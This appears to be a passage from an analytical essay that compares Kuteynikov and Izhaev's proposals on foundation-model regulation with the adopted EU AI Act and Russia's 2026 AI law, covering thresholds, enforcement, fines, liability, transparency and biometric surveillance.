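The article's first proposal is to keep the rules for foundation models separate from those for general-purpose systems. The rules for models would reflect the different companies involved at each stage, while the rules for systems would vary with risk. The 2024 law broadly adopted this proposal. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, observes that general-purpose AI is the only area in which the law regulates models as distinct from systems. A chatbot's risk class still depends on its use, whatever duties apply to its underlying model.

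Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, count 25 requirements for general-purpose models in the adopted text. Most require the provider to give information to authorities or to businesses that build on the model. For models without systemic risk, the only requirement beyond disclosure is to have a policy for complying with copyright law.

His second proposal, stricter conditions for frontier systems, became law in part. The adopted law applies the extra duties to models instead of systems. It presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. According to estimates that Bommasani and colleagues cite, eight models from seven developers met the criterion in August 2024,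 including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and the largest Llama 3.1.

Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law does not require a licence or an independent audit before release, though Kuteynikov and Izhaev thought both might eventually be necessary for the most powerful models.

The choice of computing power as the default criterion was contentious. Google (2023) argued in a lobbying paper during the negotiations that any additional tier should depend on a model's performance in evaluations, and that voluntary codes should settle the details. Kuteynikov and his co-authors had warned in general terms that lobbying by large technology companies made a balanced compromise harder. The adopted law uses computing power as the default criterion despite Google's position, but the Commission can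 also designate a model on other grounds, such as evaluation results or the number of business users. Providers can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the whole category of general-purpose models is inconsistent with a risk-based approach. A model above the threshold does carry the same duties whether people use it to write poems or to plan surgery. The best defence of the category is that a developer cannot know in advance how people will use its model.

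**The adopted law also includes only part of the third proposal, a right to refuse the use of one's data for training.** Kuteynikov and Izhaev wanted people to be able to prohibit the use of their data or property, and noted that some companies had begun to allow this voluntarily. Stability AI accepted requests from authors to remove their works from its datasets, and OpenAI had announced that it would not collect data labelled "Do Not Train". Their discussion leaves out a 2019 EU copyright directive that already let rightsholders opt their works out of automated text and data mining.

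The adopted law requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. A photographer can therefore, in principle, keep her pictures out of a training set, but the people in them gain no equivalent right under the AI Act and would have to rely on data protection law. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, but the adopted law, unlike the Parliament's version, does not require the summary to single out copyrighted works.

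The law left out the fourth proposal, access for researchers. The Parliament's text allowed tests only in regulatory sandboxes, and the authors thought that independent experts with open access could monitor quality and spot threats early. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does provide for access by outside researchers. Under the AI Act, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but a university team that suspects a dangerous flaw cannot demand to test the model.

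The law's special rules for AI released under open licences mostly loosen requirements, whereas Kuteynikov and Izhaev's fifth proposal called for additional ones. They wanted a model's level of danger to determine how openly its developer could release it, with a ban on open release for market-leading models because of the risk of leaks and misuse.

Open models might need different treatment because they are easier to examine but harder to control, as the Stanford scores show. EleutherAI, which publishes its models, earned 19 of 20 points for disclosing its data and computing resources, whereas Google earned 11 of 12 for how it managed the deployment of its closed model, PaLM 2.

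The adopted law gives more weight to the first effect. Providers of open models without systemic risk do not have to prepare the documentation for authorities and downstream businesses, though they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Providers of models above the systemic-risk threshold lose this exemption, but open release remains legal. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is not always enough to qualify for the exemption, because many such models have licences that restrict their use.

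### The AI Office, national authorities and fines

Kuteynikov and Izhaev say little about enforcement. They describe the AI Office as a new EU body that the Commission would consult on classifying high-risk systems and that would help turn general principles into technical standards. They do not discuss who should investigate a model provider or how large the fines should be, although their argument makes both questions pressing. A national inspector who examines the travel agency's chatbot will be able to see only as much of the underlying model as the agency can.

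On 7 November 2023, a week after the article appeared, the Council's Spanish presidency took up the issue. It proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to enforce certain duties of foundation model providers, including the power to demand access to a model. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes the plan.

The adopted law follows the same idea. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It can request documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office also has powers over a system if the same company developed both the system and its model, as with ChatGPT.

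In the example, the AI Office supervises the model company and a national authority supervises the agency's chatbot. The agency can complain to the AI Office if it believes the model company has broken the rules. If the chatbot screens job applicants and the national authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. This arrangement deals with the problem of paid access better than a duty on the agency could.

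The model company faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Parliament's text had set 2% or €10 million. The 3% and €15 million limits also apply to the agency if it fails to disclose that its chatbot is a machine, except that a small firm faces the lower of the two amounts. With a turnover of €5 million, its maximum would be €150,000. The fine for using a banned system can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million.

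Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In late 2026, the agency's supplier might therefore have to provide full documentation for its newest model but still have months to prepare it for the older model that the chatbot runs on.

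Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, question how enforceable these rules are. One reason for doubt is that the Commission depends heavily on what providers disclose. Bommasani and colleagues criticise the lack of a system for users and other outsiders to report harm from models with systemic risk. The agency's right to complain is useful only if it notices that something is wrong.

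### After the law's adoption

Kuteynikov does not appear to have published a detailed analysis of Regulation 2024/1689. Searches in Russian and English turned up no article, post or interview of his on the subject. The June 2024 article on civil liability mentions in one sentence that the EU has adopted a comprehensive law with requirements that vary by risk. The footnote to that sentence cites his and Izhaev's 2023 article on the draft.

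In the 2024 article, Izhaev and Kuteynikov return to foundation models and consider who should be liable when these models cause harm. They would treat the models as low-risk by default, so a developer would be liable only if it was at fault. If someone fine-tunes a model for a high-risk product, strict liability would apply, and the victim would not have to show fault. Either the model's developer or whoever fine-tuned it could be liable, depending on the circumstances.

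This approach differs from the EU's systemic-risk tier, which imposes duties on the most capable models whatever their use. It is also hard to reconcile with the authors' reason for applying fault-based liability to low-risk systems. They expect such systems to be technically simpler and less autonomous, which makes it easier for a victim to establish who did what. Large foundation models are neither simple nor easy to inspect, as they argued in 2023. A customer who loses money because of the travel agency's chatbot would still have to prove whether the error came from the model or from the way the agency set it up.

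## What Kuteynikov draws from the Act for Russian lawmakers

In their 2023 article, Kuteynikov and Izhaev give four reasons for Russians to study the EU draft. Russia, like most countries, had so far approved policy documents on AI rather than laws. The most relevant was the Russian Concept, the government's 2020 document on regulating AI and robotics until 2024, and its principles largely resembled the draft's. EU rules also tend to shape other countries' laws, which lawyers call the "Brussels effect", and had already done so for data, competition, the environment and food safety. Finally, technology companies that want to sell abroad need to know where regulation is heading.

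The draft applied to a provider anywhere in the world if people in the EU used its system's output. A company in Kazan that screened job applicants for an employer in Riga would have had to comply even without an office in the EU. The article does not discuss how sanctions weakened this reason for Russian firms, whose business in Europe had already been cut deeply after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

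The similarity of principles also needs qualifying. Kuteynikov and Izhaev point out that the Russian Concept expressly adopts a risk-based approach, yet a year earlier the monograph had recommended that Russia adopt one. The two are consistent if the Concept names the approach without sorting AI systems into classes, and their descriptions of the Concept mention no classes.

None of the four reasons is an argument for copying the Act, and the 2023 article does not argue for that. The article discusses Russia only in its introduction. The advice to Russian lawmakers is in the two 2022 works.

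### Seven problems and twelve tasks

The Russian Concept lists seven problems that the law has to solve and twelve general tasks for lawmakers, followed by tasks for particular sectors. In their 2022 article, Kuteynikov and colleagues argue that the general tasks should correspond to the problems. They do so only in part:

| Problem | Corresponding task |
|---|---|
| Developers lack data for training | Improve the rules on data |
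| The subject and limits of regulation are unclear | None, according to the authors |
| People need to know when they are dealing with AI | None |
| Legal "delegation" of decisions to AI | Regulate the use of AI in legally significant decisions |
| Liability for harm | Assign liability and develop insurance |
| Rights in intellectual property | Protect those rights |
| AI relies on probabilities and cannot always explain its decisions fully | None, according to the authors |

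They take the last gap most seriously, because they think the wider use of AI in public life depends on transparent and accountable algorithms. The gap on the subject of regulation is more debatable, because one of the twelve tasks is a flexible approach to terminology, and deciding what counts as AI partly decides what the law covers. They are not troubled by the missing task on identification, since a company can solve that problem by telling people they are dealing with a machine.

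They also object that some tasks, such as easing exports and drafting international agreements, address none of the listed problems, though they consider these tasks necessary. This objection is about how the Concept is written, since officials can improve export rules even if the list contains no matching problem. But under the Concept, nobody had the job of making algorithms transparent.

### Appealing against an automated decision

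The Concept did not make clear what "delegating" decisions to AI meant. Kuteynikov and his co-authors supposed that it meant allowing AI to make decisions with legal effect, and the wording of the corresponding task suggests that they were right. In their view, lawmakers should not allow such delegation until they have dealt with the opacity of AI systems. People who cannot find out how a system reached its decision cannot judge whether the decision was justified and fair, so in practice they lose the right to appeal.

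Suppose a city office lets an AI system decide on housing subsidies, and the system rejects an applicant. If the office tells her that her income is over the limit, she can produce her payslips. If it tells her only that she scored 0.41 and needed 0.5, she can still appeal, but she does not know what to dispute. The official reviewing her case may not know either, and rerunning the same data will give the same score.

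Russia's personal data law offers her some help. Article 16 allows fully automated decisions with legal effect only with the person's written consent or where a federal law provides for them. The office must also explain the procedure and consider her objections. But it may tell her only that a model scores each application, which would not help her.

An appeal could work without examining how the algorithm works, if an official had to reassess the application from scratch and give reasons. Kuteynikov and his co-authors do not consider this option. It would allow some decisions to be delegated to algorithms earlier than they propose, but officials would have to decide the disputed cases themselves.

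### Sector rules and experiments

Kuteynikov and his co-authors approve of the Concept's systematic structure and separate tasks for sectors such as health care, transport, finance and space. They think that universal rules are not always sensible when technology changes quickly, and that sector rules can take account of particular products. Yet they also praised the EU proposal for covering every field. A country can have both universal and sector rules, but they do not say which questions each should cover.

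They also consider the law on experimental legal regimes important. Since 2021 it has allowed companies to use AI under special rules in areas including medicine, farming and public administration. According to the monograph, more than 70 organisations had proposed such regimes by the time of writing, but only three proposals had received favourable opinions. One was from Yandex's testing company, which wanted to run some cars with a test driver in the front passenger seat and others with no driver on board. The other two were for drones to deliver goods, take aerial photographs and do farm work.

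The monograph describes Russia's policy as "non-interference" until at least 2025, with general rules to follow once the experiments had produced results. Lawmakers would not have learned much about automated hiring or welfare decisions from three proposals that all concerned transport.

### What the monograph recommends

Kuteynikov and his co-authors thought some questions could not wait for the experiments. The monograph separates urgent measures from those that could go into a new concept after 2025.

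The most urgent concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in the street. Human rights groups had counted such systems in 13 regions, and the authorities planned to combine them. When people challenged the cameras, the courts always sided with the state. The authors recommend a temporary ban until lawmakers have drafted rules and discussed them widely with the public. The rules would:

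- list the situations and places in which the authorities may identify people, and say how to inform the public;
- prohibit identification based on discriminatory characteristics;
- guarantee the protection and destruction of personal data;
- require regular audits;
- prohibit the transfer of Russian citizens' data to other states.

The ban would have gone further than the limits on police use in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The authors also want legislation to prevent social scoring, whether nationwide, in one region or in one area of life. No Russian authority had openly announced such a scheme, but the state was merging databases and services that could support one.

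The other urgent measure the authors propose would help companies by creating a legal category of "anonymous data", with a procedure for anonymising personal data so that developers could use them without the usual restrictions.

For the period after 2025, they recommend defining AI by its capacity to learn and its autonomy. They would also classify systems by risk, but with more criteria than the EU used, adding a system's technical characteristics, context of use and autonomy to the threat to human rights. They expect this to help companies work out which class a product belongs to. It would more likely make that harder, because a company would have to weigh several factors without knowing how much each one counts.

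Their proposal on liability starts from a hypothetical case in which an AI system that controls a dam opens the emergency gates one night and floods thousands of homes. The cause could be a software error, a faulty sensor or outside interference, and investigators may never find out which. The authors therefore reject liability based on fault. In their reading of Russian law, the owner of the system is usually liable without fault, unless a defect makes the manufacturer or service provider liable. They would keep this strict liability but place it on whoever has the most control over the system, usually the operator, who maintains the software and data.

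Under this rule, the owner and the operator could spend years arguing about who had more control while the flooded households wait. Strict liability is supposed to spare victims that kind of dispute. By 2024 Izhaev and Kuteynikov had changed their position and accepted fault-based liability for low-risk systems.

The recommendations on transparency fill the gap the authors found in the Concept. Systems would keep an automatic log throughout their life cycle. The public would be able to read about a system's developer, purpose, limitations and test results. Developers would have to check that their data were objective and representative, and a state body would audit them regularly.

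The authors would also prohibit training on data about sex, age, ethnicity, religion, political views and other characteristics that could lead to biased decisions. This would not reliably prevent discrimination, because a model can infer some of these characteristics from other data, such as ethnicity from a postcode. It would also make discrimination harder to detect, since an auditor needs data on people's sex to check whether a system treats women worse than men.

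The transparency rules would not fully help the mother who was refused a subsidy either. She could read general information about the system, and an auditor could examine its log, but none of the listed rules requires anyone to tell her why she was refused.

The last recommendation, meant for the longer term, would let an owner register an AI system as an agent with a public list of its powers, much as a charter defines what a company may do. Any deal the system made outside those powers would be void, at least at first. This would protect the owner, but the other party would have to check the register before every transaction.

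### What comes from the EU

Some of these ideas come from European sources. The authors name EU law as the model for anonymisation, and they take the principle of greatest control from a report by experts advising the European Commission. Risk classes, event logs, representative data and limits on social scoring all have close parallels in the 2021 proposal. The authors also wanted a register of AI techniques, which would have worked much like the proposal's annex, which the Commission could update. The proposal has no parallel to registering AI systems as agents with limited powers or to the ban on sending biometric data abroad.

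The monograph goes further than the EU did on audits. It calls for regular external audits by the state and does not limit them to high-risk systems. This is surprising, because its authors feared that the EU's requirements would slow the industry, and two of them approved of internal control a year later.

### Stepanyan's answer

In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Armen Stepanyan, then at Russia's Ministry of Economic Development, asked whether Russia should adopt the same law and concluded that it would do better to introduce individual rules. He argued that a comprehensive act would require many changes to legislation and enforcement, which were not obviously worthwhile. But he thought the field could be ready for a Russian AI act in one to three years.

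His doubts mostly concern institutions. The EU proposal relied on terms that require judgement, such as "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Russia had little experience of applying such terms, because its personal data law was its only major digital law with a risk-based approach. The regulator, Roskomnadzor, enforced that law formally and concentrated on fines, and its guidance was fragmentary and vague. Stepanyan warned that developers could feel insecure or even afraid in these conditions.

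This objection is more practical than any that Kuteynikov and his co-authors raise. They say much about what Russian rules should contain but little about whether Russian agencies could apply them well, and their proposal for a state auditor depends heavily on agencies being able to do so.

Stepanyan also reports the Commission's cost estimates, which the 2022 article lacks. Meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is roughly 5% to 9% of the system's price, not counting human oversight. He was more worried about the fines, which he thought could bankrupt small developers.

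He recommended some parts of the proposal. He thought Russian law should adopt the duty of confidentiality for regulators who see a company's secrets, and that firms in special economic zones could use voluntary codes of conduct. He noted, as the monograph did, that Russia lacked limits on street cameras. The authorities promoted them as a way to find missing children, but no rule prohibited other uses.

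### Russia's 2026 law

Russia adopted its first AI law in July 2026, about two years after the period Stepanyan had suggested ended. The government had begun with an approach closer to a risk-based one. In February it planned to restrict AI mainly in sensitive areas such as health care, education, the courts and public safety, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). A bill published on 18 March covered the full cycle of developing, introducing and using AI, as a 2026 briefing by the law firm BGP Litigation explains. The presidential council on civil legislation criticised the bill, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and parliament passed a much narrower text.

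Federal Law No. 243-FZ regulates only large foundation models. According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, such a model must have at least a billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), suit many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Recital 98 of the EU's AI Act uses the same figure as a sign that a model is general-purpose. This may be a small case of the Brussels effect, or a coincidence, since a billion is a round number.

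Otherwise the two laws have little in common. The EU's duties depend mainly on what a model can do or what people use it for, while Russia's depend largely on who controls the model and where it runs. The Russian law creates the categories of "sovereign" and "national" models. Models in either category may receive state support, and the government may make them compulsory in some sectors. To qualify, a model must have a developer under Russian control, process requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and comply with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A sovereign model must be Russian at every stage of development, while a national one may use open foreign components.

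The first provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and most duties begin on 1 March 2027. Much of the detail is still missing. On 27 November, CNews (2026) reported that the digital development ministry had published draft by-laws on these models for public comment.

The law partly defines the subject of regulation, which Kuteynikov and his co-authors found missing from the Concept, but only for one kind of AI. On identification, it leaves it to users to label AI-generated content. Platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must provide the means to add a label.

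The Russian law does less for transparency. Developers of sovereign and national models must take security measures, set operating rules and keep enough technical documentation for others to assess safety. Neither Pepeliaev Group nor the law firm sl.legal, in *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), mentions event logs, outside audits or a duty to explain decisions. The law's principles include human rights, according to the publisher Open Systems (2026), but a principle does not specify an office's duties to an applicant.

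On training data, the law goes against Kuteynikov and Izhaev's 2023 proposal for a right to refuse. Developers of sovereign and national models may train on copyrighted works without consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or if the work is freely accessible. A photographer who wants to keep her pictures out of such a model would have to put them behind a technical barrier.

The rules on liability have also changed little since the monograph. Parliament removed the bill's detailed division of responsibility, and according to sl.legal, the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties for breaking the new law.

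The most important gap concerns decisions by the state. The Moskva news agency (2026) reported that the version that passed its first reading allowed other federal laws and presidential acts to set special rules for AI in public administration, policing and state security. The published summaries mention no moratorium on biometric identification and no ban on social scoring. A system built only to score subsidy applications would not count as a large foundation model, so the mother in the example would still have to rely on Article 16 of the personal data law and the ordinary rules on appeals.
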